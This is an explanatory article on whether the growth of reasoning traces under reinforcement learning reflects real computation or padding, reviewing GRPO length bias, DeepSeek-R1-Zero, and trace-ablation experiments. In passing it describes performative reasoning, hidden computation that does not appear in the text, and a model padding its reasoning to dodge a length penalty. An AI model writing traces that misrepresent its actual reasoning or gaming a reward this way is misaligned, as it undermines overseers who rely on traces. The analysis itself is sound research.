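# Is the Growth of Reasoning Traces under Reinforcement Learning Computation or Padding?

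## What grows during training, and what the extra text might be doing

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the model makes one pass over all the text so far, assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and samples one. That token is added to the input for the next pass. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes after the question and before its final answer.

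Developers now commonly train models on such traces by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the kinds that score higher become more likely. During this training, the traces often get longer, sometimes growing from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Researchers disagree about what the added text does. It may contain working that the answer depends on, it may give the network extra passes to compute things that don't appear in the text, or it may do nothing, which would matter to anyone who reads traces to oversee an AI system.

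### Guess and check

The training discussed here is outcome-based reinforcement learning, also known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It rewards a response only for the correctness of its final answer, whatever the trace contains. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, describe it as guess-and-check. The model writes several responses to the same question. A checker, often a simple program, compares each final answer with the known one and gives a 1 or a 0. Training then updates the network to make the successful responses more likely and the failed ones less likely.

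A widely used recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It gives response *i* an "advantage" by comparing its reward with the rewards of the other responses to that question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes 16 responses and 4 are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the step that solved the problem gets the same credit as an idle "hmm" two lines later. Some training objectives also have a length bias, meaning that they favour longer or shorter responses for reasons other than correctness.

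Even without such a bias, the loop can lengthen traces, sometimes for a good reason. Tsilivis and colleagues built a small example in which a model had to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the examples it first learned from included the running product after every number, and the rest gave only the answer. After this training, a quarter of the model's sampled responses were long, and those were correct. The rest were short guesses, which were correct half the time.

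Training only on the correct responses increases the share of long ones. Of 100 attempts, all 25 long ones are correct but only about 37 of the 75 short ones are, so long responses make up 40% of the next round's training data. Another round raises the share to 57%, and a third to 73%. In the actual experiments, brief reinforcement learning raised accuracy from chance to 100% as response length grew from 1 token to 50. Each added token held a running product that was needed to produce the next token. The experimenters could be sure that the growth in this case was computation because they had designed the task.

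### DeepSeek-R1-Zero's two curves

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning traces nobody designed. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, a network that had learned only to predict text, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and rule-based checks rewarded a correct final answer and, separately, the use of tags to mark off the reasoning.

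*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) plots accuracy and average response length over the 10,400 steps of training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, measured as the average share of single attempts that were correct. (The original January version gave the final value as 71.0%.) Average response length also rose, but the paper gives it only as a curve, with a description in the text of "hundreds to thousands of tokens".

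DeepSeek's researchers interpreted the two curves together. They wrote that the model had learned to solve problems with more "thinking time", and that the increase was "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". They also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that their frequency had risen five- to sevenfold. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, retains this interpretation. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reviewers' comments led the team to tone down its humanlike descriptions of the model. The team kept the phrase "thinking time", along with an admission that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes overthinks simple questions.

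The reading is plausible, but the curves can't establish it. They cover different questions, since accuracy is measured on AIME problems and length on the training set. More importantly, every training step changes the whole network, so the model might have become better at mathematics and, separately, more long-winded. Accuracy and length would then both rise over the same 10,400 steps and look related even if neither drove the other.

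The nearest thing to an experiment in the paper is a change that DeepSeek made partway through. At step 8,200 it doubled the maximum length of a response, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both curves jumped. That sits awkwardly with "rather than external modifications". It also has an unexciting explanation. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer earns nothing, even if its reasoning is valid, as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, points out. A higher limit lets more responses finish. Whether the tokens that had used up the old allowance were doing any work is a separate matter. (The word "wait", nearly absent early in training, also spiked after step 8,000, at about the time the limit changed.)

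The reflective vocabulary is also weaker evidence than it looks. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek's base model, which had had no reinforcement learning, and it already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. *Re²* (2026), which examined traces from a related training method, does attribute their growth to more self-reflection, error correction and strategy switching. It also found that wrong traces were noticeably longer than right ones, because many failed attempts kept patching a flawed beginning.

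In other training runs, response length did not rise with the score. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. Its average score on held-out problems rose from 0.49 to a best of 0.90 while its median response got shorter. Some of that gain may come from responses that now finished within the length limit, but the paper did not measure how many did. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) found that responses from three other models got shorter on most benchmarks, and attributes the models' earlier verbosity to self-checking of little use. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), traces on questions about audio shrank almost to nothing under plain GRPO.

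*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes rewarding a small model directly for writing more. The model wrote much more, but its accuracy hardly changed. This doesn't refute DeepSeek's interpretation of R1-Zero, since the models and tasks differ. But it does show that length and accuracy don't always rise together, so finding out what the extra text does requires examining the traces themselves.

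### Four roles for an added token

Here is an invented trace for the question "What is 17 × 24?"

> 17 × 20 = 340.
>
> . . . . . . . . . .
>
> That makes 408 altogether.
>
> Check: 24 × 10 = 240 and 24 × 7 = 168, and 240 + 168 = 408.
>
> So 17 times 24, which is what the question asked for, comes to 408.

The partial product, 340, is **written computation**, meaning trace text whose content later steps and the answer depend on. To get from 340 to 408, the model still needs 17 × 4 = 68, which appears nowhere in the trace. If the network computed 68 during the passes that produced the dots, then the dots are **filler**, tokens whose wording is unrelated to the problem but whose positions the model uses to compute. The 68 is then hidden computation, work done in the network's internal activations (the numbers its layers pass along) and not stated in its text. This can happen because every extra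 token brings another pass through the network, and later passes can use what earlier ones computed. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) reports that earlier work showed meaningless tokens can help on algorithmic tasks, though models needed dense supervision to learn to use them.

The recheck is a **confirming check**, a verification step that could have changed the answer but, in this trace, did not. If the model had written 398 by mistake, the second route through 240 and 168 could have exposed the error. Deleting the check from this trace would not affect the answer, but training a model never to check might make it much less accurate. Judging the value of checks therefore requires many traces, including some with errors.

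The last line repeats a result the trace has already reached and checked. It is **padding**, meaning tokens that help the answer neither through their content nor by giving the model room for more computation.

The dots are also padding if the network already had 68 available when it produced 340. The text would be the same either way, so a reader can't tell filler from padding, even though only removing filler lowers accuracy. The same problem arises with ordinary words, since a stock phrase like "let me think about this carefully" could serve as filler just as a row of dots could.

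This limits what we can learn by trimming traces. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found its traces full of redundant steps and circular logic after the first stage. To compress them, they took the shortest correct response to each question and had the model delete whatever it judged redundant. Much of the deleted text was presumably padding, but the model judged redundancy by wording, which doesn't distinguish filler from padding.

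The role of a piece of text also depends on the model that writes it. A weak model may need to write the partial product 340, but if a strong model has 408 ready before it writes anything, the partial product is padding too. This is called performative reasoning, meaning text that reads as deliberation although the model's internal state already holds a confident answer. A single trace can mix all four roles, as this one does if the supposition about the dots is right, and a trace of ten thousand tokens could mix them in almost any proportion. So the useful question about growth under training is what share of the new tokens plays each role.

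### Telling the roles apart

Experimenters have four main ways to find out. They can cut text from a trace, either by deleting a passage or by forced answering, which means stopping the trace partway and making the model answer at once. They can alter what a passage says. They can replace it with an equal number of dots, which removes the words and keeps the positions. And they can read the model's activations. For the first three, the example should come out roughly like this:

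| Passage | Cut it | Alter it | Replace it with dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 (written computation) | Answer suffers | Answer follows the change | Answer suffers |
| Dots (as filler) | Answer suffers | No effect | No effect |
| Recheck (confirming check) | No effect here | May make the model reconsider | No effect here |
| Restatement (padding) | No effect | Ideally no effect | No effect |

No single column distinguishes all four possibilities. Cutting passages shows which ones this answer needed, but it doesn't distinguish written computation from filler. Replacing the text with dots can separate those two. If accuracy holds with the dots but drops when the positions are removed too, the model was using the positions rather than the words.

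Altering is the natural test for written computation. If an experimenter changes 340 to 350, a model that relies on the line should answer 418. The last row is qualified with "ideally" because an edit can create a dependence that was not there before. If the experimenter edits the restatement to read 409, the model may copy 409 into its answer, although it would have answered 408 without the restatement. For confirming checks, altering is the most informative of the three tests, because the experimenter can plant an error earlier in the trace and see whether the recheck catches it. If the recheck never catches the error, on any problem, it was padding.

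Researchers usually read activations by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal numbers. If a probe can recover 68 partway along the dots but not before them, that points to hidden computation. If it can recover 408 before the trace begins, most of the trace may be padding. But a probe can recover information that the network isn't using, so the result is stronger if experiments that cut or replace parts of the trace support it.

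## How the training objective can lengthen traces without better reasoning

One cause of longer traces lies in the formula that turns rewards into model updates. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which in its original form penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. Two months after DeepSeek presented the model, Liu and colleagues pointed out this bias and argued that it caused some of the lengthening that others had taken for deeper reasoning.

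### Dividing by length

For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ responses. If $n_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage, GRPO maximises the average, over questions, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability under the model that wrote it. It starts at 1. If the advantage is positive, the total grows as this ratio rises, so training makes the token more likely. If the advantage is negative, training makes it less likely. The clip removes any gain from pushing the ratio beyond a small range around 1, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much. (Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.)

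The factor $1/n_i$ is the part that matters for length. It turns the sum over a response's tokens into an average, so every response has equal weight in the total, however long it is.

Take a group of four responses with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 and lengths of 200, 200, 400 and 1,000 tokens. A quarter of the responses are right, as in the earlier example of 4 in 16, so the advantages are the same: +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Leaving out the common factor of 1/4, the weights are:

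| Response | Advantage | Weight on each token | Weight on the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1.73 | +0.0087 | +1.73 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0029 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0014 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.0006 | −0.58 |

Each token of the 1,000-token wrong answer gets a fifth of the penalty on each token of the 200-token one. Among right answers, a short one gets more encouragement per token than a long one. Dividing by length therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

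### Taking the division out

Liu and colleagues proposed a fix called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which drops the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. In the code, a constant such as the maximum response length replaces each response's own length. In the example group, the advantages become +0.75 and −0.25, and every token of a wrong answer gets the same penalty whether the answer has 200 tokens or 1,000.

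The direction that raises average reward fastest depends on the log-probability of each whole response, which is a sum over its tokens. GRPO divides that sum by the response's length. Because length varies between responses, this gives long responses too little weight and biases the update somewhat away from that direction. Subtracting the group's mean reward only rescales the expected update by a constant, so it doesn't cause this bias.

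Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. If 8 of 16 responses are right, the standard deviation is 0.5. If only 1 is right, it is 0.24, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Alibaba's small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics problems. Response length rose with reward under both objectives. Once the reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On the test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO shortened wrong answers the most, as expected from the formula, without reducing accuracy.

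They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model that is weak at mathematics, after further pretraining it on mathematical text. With GRPO, accuracy and length again rose together, the pattern that had drawn attention to R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO curbed the rise in length and still improved accuracy. One of these Llama models went from an average of 0.1% on five benchmarks to 20.7%.

This is the most direct evidence that the objective itself lengthens traces, but it comes from small models. Dr. GRPO also removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the division by length alone.

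Implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO descends, had the same flaw. PPO's formula doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues checked five public codebases that implement it for language models and found that all five did. They suspect the habit carried over from pretraining, where every chunk of text has the same length and the division is harmless. Two of the five, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, came from attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's training. Responses grew in those projects too, which had looked like confirmation from a different algorithm even though the code shared GRPO's flaw.

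### "Aha" passages before and after training

Even if the objective can produce length by itself, the reflective wording might still be a sign that the extra text is useful. DeepSeek's base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues found such wording in nearly all the base models they examined.

Such passages are hard to count. In one response, "check again" only meant to try the next value of *k*. The researchers therefore used a short list of phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", left out "wait" because it gave too many false alarms, and also had a second language model judge each response. Model families differed in which phrases they used most, perhaps because of differences in pretraining data.

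To test whether reflection improved accuracy, they sampled 100 responses to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. For nearly half of these questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without.

This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem, because a model may be more likely to write "let me recheck" when an attempt is going badly. Rechecking would then look useless even if it rescued some of those attempts. Reflection might also help during training by widening the range of approaches the model tries, a possibility the researchers acknowledge. Still, a rise in reflective passages does not by itself show that longer traces contain better reasoning.

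### The same division can shorten traces

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, accept that GRPO has this bias but argue that it matters little there, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The worked group is consistent with this, since the right answer has a total weight of +1.73 and the three wrong answers together have −1.73.

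Equal totals don't remove the problem, though, because the longest wrong answer in a group still receives the smallest penalty per token. The researchers also didn't train a model using GRPO without the division, the comparison that would test their claim.

Their main target is Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that computes one ratio for a whole response and clips the response as a unit:

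$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big),\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i)}\right)^{1/n_i}$$

The fraction compares the probability of the whole response, $o_i$, under the new and old models, and the exponent reintroduces the division by length. Practitioners usually set the upper clipping limit further from 1 than the lower one. A wrong answer, whose ratio is falling, therefore reaches its limit sooner than a right answer does, and beyond that limit it no longer contributes to the update. The answers that remain are mostly right, and among right answers the division by length favours short ones.

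In a test on a model that handles images and text, responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, with only the loss function changed between runs. Responses also lengthened under GSPO when the researchers added a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data.

They then multiplied each response's term by its length, which cancelled the division. In one text model, the average response grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. In another, responses grew from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.6%. Removing the division therefore lengthened traces here, although it shortened them in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Its effect depends on which responses dominate the update, and a biased objective can prevent useful growth as well as cause useless growth.

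Another widely used alternative is DAPO, a training recipe that Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, developed at the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It replaces the two averages in GRPO with a single average over all the tokens in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i}n_i}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min(\dots)$$

In the worked group, this divides every token's advantage by 1,800, so tokens in a long wrong answer no longer get a smaller penalty than those in a short one. Yu and colleagues had noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which averaging within each response did not penalise enough. They blamed that averaging for an "unhealthy increase in entropy and response length", where entropy measures how random the model's choice of tokens is. Switching to the single average raised their 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score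 only from 41% to 42%, but made training more stable and length growth steadier.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging over all tokens gives wrong answers more combined weight than right ones whenever the wrong answers are longer on average, as they usually are. The update then concentrates on suppressing failures. In the worked group, the three wrong answers contain 1,600 of the 1,800 tokens, so their combined weight is about 2.7 times that of the right answer. In the paper's experiments, token averaging tended to do better on one model, and averaging within responses was more stable on another. As a compromise, the paper proposes averaging over tokens separately among the right and the wrong answers. Dr. GRPO makes the updates noisier, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). An objective without length bias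 therefore does not necessarily train the best model.

### Learning from failure

Wrong answers can also lengthen traces in ways that don't involve the division by length. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They compared GRPO with two simpler methods. One made the model's right answers more likely and its wrong ones less likely, and the other trained on the right answers alone.

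Under GRPO and the method that trained on both right and wrong answers, wrong responses first got shorter and then much longer, while right ones lengthened slightly. Responses did not grow this way when training used only right answers. The researchers attribute the lengthening to spreading each advantage evenly over a response's tokens and scaling it by length.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it varied the use of wrong answers, not the scaling. It also doesn't show that the growth in trace length was useless. The model trained only on right answers solved 53.6% of the test problems, while the one trained with GRPO solved 71.4%. On a smaller model, training only on right answers did better, with 44.0% against 37.7% for GRPO.

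Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, traced a similar effect in PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial response. Each token's advantage depends on how that prediction changes from that token onward, and a setting called λ, often 0.95, controls how much the final result affects earlier tokens. With λ at 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of the gap between the actual reward and the last prediction.

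Added up over a long response, these shares come to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20, whatever the length. If the code then averages over $T$ tokens, and the final surprise is $R$, the average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With a surprise of −0.5, the formula gives −0.05 for a 200-token response and −0.01 for a 1,000-token one. The loss has the opposite sign, so it is smaller for the longer failed response. For positive rewards, the formula favours shorter responses.

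To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained a small model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses got longer and the loss fell, which they took as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. But the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss, so the loss would have fallen even if something else had made the responses longer. The experiment does show that responses can get longer when the model has no correct answers to learn from.

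A more concrete mechanism comes from their analysis of GRPO. Every finished response ends with a token that stops the text. Penalising a wrong answer lowers the probability of stopping at that point, so the model tends to carry on. This would happen without any division by length, and Dr. GRPO doesn't prevent it. (Fatemi and colleagues also dispute the explanation of GRPO's bias given above, on the ground that a longer response adds terms to the sum as well as to the divisor. That is why the last column of the table is the same for every wrong answer. It doesn't change the weights per token, and both sides agree that GRPO favours longer wrong answers.)

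Fatemi and colleagues point out that a model that keeps writing after a wrong answer may stumble on the right one, and that training then reinforces the longer response. In this way, text that began as a side effect of the update rule can become computation.

The same team also ran GRPO on unsolvable problems, and responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, whereas PPO had lengthened them. When every response in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the objective contains only the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Length therefore changed under both algorithms even though neither had any successful reasoning to reward.

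Some of the growth is also easy to reverse. Fatemi and colleagues took two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output and trained them further with PPO on just eight problems, of a kind the models could sometimes solve. Average response length on four benchmarks fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger, while average accuracy rose slightly. The average rose because of a large gain on general science questions. On all three mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points for both models. Much of the text that the training removed was therefore unnecessary, but perhaps not all of it.

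### Spillover to easy questions

When every response to a question is correct, the advantages are zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected questions that their model answered correctly every time before training. Responses to these questions still got longer during GRPO training, whether the questions were in the training set or held out.

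Words such as "however" and "wait" became more frequent on both easy and hard questions, and the increase was larger on hard ones. Wu and colleagues infer that the model learns to hesitate and check its work on hard questions, where this may help, and then does the same on easy ones. The same pattern appeared when they trained the model to imitate worked examples, so it isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

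On easy questions, the added text is presumably a mixture of padding and confirming checks, since the answers were right without it. The spillover also makes the length bias harder to contain, because a bias that acts directly only on failures could lengthen successful traces too. Wu and colleagues kept GRPO's division by length, so part of what the model carried over may have started as a bias towards long wrong answers.

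### Rewards that favour longer text

Sometimes longer outputs earn higher rewards. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained models on mathematics and science questions together with open-ended tasks such as writing. A program can't check open-ended responses against a known answer, so another language model scored them from −5 to 5. Models used this way tend to give longer text higher scores. In a run without a length penalty, the answers to open-ended requests grew rapidly while the thinking that preceded them stayed about the same length.

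GRPO's division by response length can't explain this, because the training averaged the loss over all tokens, as DAPO does. The training also wasn't strictly outcome-based, so the result is weak evidence about mathematics. But it shows that growth in total response length is a poor measure of reasoning, because all of that growth may be in the answer.

As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues introduced a penalty that starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the thinking. The thinking then grew too, which they describe as more deliberate reasoning. But a model can avoid the penalty and keep the long answer that the judge prefers by adding any text to the thinking, so some of the new thinking may have been padding.

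In the audio experiments mentioned earlier, the choice of reward also determined whether traces shrank or grew. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* reports that traces shrank under plain GRPO but grew without limit with a reward for the reasoning steps and no length penalty.

### Growth under an unbiased objective

This does not explain all of the lengthening. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B comparison, responses also grew longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. They grew longer under DAPO too, although their length stagnated or declined for long periods.

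The length bias alone doesn't easily explain the length of R1-Zero's responses. Liu and colleagues compared them with the base model's on the same 500 mathematics questions. The average wrong answer had grown from 1,039 characters to 8,206 and the average right answer from 621 to 4,965, both about eightfold, although GRPO's division by response length should have favoured shorter right answers. Part of the increase in right answers may come from harder questions that only the trained model could answer, and part may come from a tendency to write at length that carried over from wrong answers. The comparison can't separate these effects from longer working that the answers needed.

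Part of the growth is therefore an artefact of how training weights and rewards responses. The growth that remains under an unbiased objective may not all be computation, because even Dr. GRPO rewards any padding in a correct response along with the steps that solved the problem.

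## When longer traces raise accuracy

Even an objective with no length bias will lengthen traces if longer responses are correct more often. Longer responses are sometimes more accurate, both because writing lets a network carry out more steps in sequence than one forward pass allows and because some methods are much easier to learn when every step appears in the text.

### More steps than layers

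Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all positions at once and can use only what the layers below it have produced. One pass therefore has room for a limited number of dependent steps, however long the question is. When the model writes down an intermediate result, that result enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. A network with 40 layers that writes 100 tokens can carry a calculation through as many as 4,000 layers in sequence. (A row of dots adds no such depth, because a dot brings no result back to the bottom, though it may give the network room for more work side by side.)

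Suppose someone numbers five cups, shuffles them many times and asks where cup 1 ended up. A model that writes out the order after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports tests of transformers on a mathematical version of this task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions.

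Theorists describe the power of written steps in terms of how many the network may take as the input length, *n*, grows. The results below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the polynomial case.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, a class fairly close to TC⁰ |
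| About *n* | At least every problem that one reading of the input with a fixed amount of memory can solve |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with gates that count how many of their inputs are on. L contains the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only as log *n*, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. The cups belong in the third row because a player needs to remember only their current order.

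The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The written tokens record the computer's state and memory, and each pass carries out the computer's next step. The 2024 paper similarly shows that *T* written steps are enough to reproduce any circuit with *T* gates.

These results apply to a network of fixed depth as inputs grow longer, and they depend on the network's numerical precision. The P result allows the precision to grow with log *n*. The claim that a trace adds power also rests on the standard assumption in complexity theory that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of P. Most importantly, the theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They establish that some problems need long traces, but a model can write a long trace without using any of the extra power.

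### How a rare method spreads

Longer traces can also help on tasks that don't need the extra depth. One is the earlier task of multiplying 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. As Tsilivis and colleagues point out, a shallow transformer can represent the whole product in one pass. Yet their models failed to learn to answer directly, even after millions of training examples, because the answer depends on all 50 numbers together and no smaller group of them gives any information about it. The models quickly learned to compute a running product, because each step depends on only two numbers, the previous product and the next number.

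Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the data for a hard task contain a few long worked solutions among many short ones. Reinforcement learning can then make long solutions common, as in the earlier example, where they started as a quarter of the responses.

Suppose instead that only 5% of responses are long, that long solutions always succeed, and that short ones succeed half the time. If each round of training copies only the correct responses, a long share of *p* becomes

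$$p' = \frac{p}{p+\frac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With long solutions of 50 tokens and short ones of a single token, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Share of long solutions | Accuracy | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 52.5% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 55% | 5.7 |
| 2 | 17% | 59% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 30% | 65% | 15.5 |
| 4 | 46% | 73% | 23.4 |

Mean length more than quadruples in three rounds because the method that works, which produces long solutions, becomes more common. The long solutions themselves do not get longer.

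The odds of a long solution double each round because long solutions succeed twice as often. If the short solutions were blind guesses at the product of two five-digit numbers, they would be right about once in ten billion tries, and a single round would leave almost nothing but long solutions. If short and long solutions succeeded equally often, the mix would stay the same, and if the short ones did better, traces would shrink. This may partly explain why some of the training runs described earlier produced shorter responses and higher scores.

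A smooth change in the mix can also look like a sudden breakthrough when evaluators have the model always choose its most probable next token, as they often do. In this task, the most probable first token is the first number, which is how every running product begins. The model then continues with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*) and otherwise stops. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping once *p* exceeds one third, which happens in round 4, and measured length and accuracy then both jump to their maximum.

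Tsilivis and colleagues saw much the same in a more realistic setting. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, on grade-school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reinforcement learning then lengthened the model's responses and quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model that had seen worked solutions to every problem. Both accuracy and length kept rising after that, and the later responses no longer resembled the worked solutions. The researchers suspect the model was drawing on its pretraining, so the simple account may explain only the first phase.

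The long method also has to work before reward can make it more common. In some runs on the ±1 task, reinforcement learning started too early, and responses got longer without necessarily becoming more accurate. For products of seven-digit numbers with only 10% worked examples, the models never learned the long method, so reinforcement learning could not reinforce it.

This account explains how useful working can cause growth without any length bias, though any chatty asides in the long solutions will spread too.

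### Accuracy at different average lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, measured how accuracy changes with response length when the training is otherwise the same. They trained three small models on mathematics, and one of them also on code, repeating the training many times with different length penalties. One penalty grows with both the length of a response and the model's success rate on the question, so it penalizes length most on easy questions.

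Accuracy usually rose with average length, peaked, and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, doing as well or slightly better without a penalty.

The researchers also looked at the most common answer to each question across many samples. The accuracy of that answer kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of single responses had stalled or was falling. An invented case shows how this can happen. Take two questions with ten responses to each:

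| | Question A | Question B | Single responses correct | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium traces | 9 right | 4 right, 5 agreeing on a wrong answer | 65% | 1 of 2 |
| Long traces | 6 right, the rest scattered | 5 right, the rest scattered | 55% | 2 of 2 |

The longer traces overturn a popular mistake on question B, but they also lead some responses to question A astray.

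Padding alone couldn't make the most common answer correct on more questions, so some of the extra text seems to have been useful even past the peak. But each point on these curves is a separately trained network, and a weaker penalty may have changed more than the length. Training also capped responses at 16,000 tokens. If testing used a similar cap, some of the scatter may come from responses that were cut off.

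Reasoning can also make wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. On 500 competition problems, when the 8-billion-parameter model gave two wrong answers to the same question, they matched 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with it off. The scatter that Nohara and colleagues found may therefore come from reasoning for too long. Taking the most common answer won't correct errors when the wrong answers agree.

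### The same plan in more words

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* compares short and long responses from the same model, because comparing different models can't isolate the effect of extra text. The researchers sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions, then paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Another language model read the responses with the numbers hidden and judged whether the plans matched.

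In the raw samples, longer responses tended to be less accurate, because models write more on attempts that are going badly. The correlation between length and accuracy was about −0.25 for one Qwen3 model. The difference almost vanished when the responses being compared followed the same plan. On the 500 competition problems, the longer responses of 13 independently trained reasoning models were only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter ones.

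Longer traces raised accuracy in a few cases. Five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output gained about 2 points, though other models trained the same way did not. Mistral-7B, which isn't a reasoning model, gained about 8 points on grade-school problems.

The researchers had a language model label the content of the extra text without telling it which response was right. Restating and elaborating were about as common when the longer response was right as when it was wrong. Checking was more common when it was right, most clearly in DeepSeek's models. In a separate test, the researchers padded concise traces to the length of the detailed ones with fluent but irrelevant text, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unpadded traces.

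This is good evidence that wordiness alone does little, but weaker evidence about the growth of traces in training, because the pairs had to share a plan. A model may need thousands of extra tokens to discover that its first approach fails and find a better one. Such a response can't be paired with one that stuck to the first approach, so the experiment leaves out one of the main things a longer trace might achieve.

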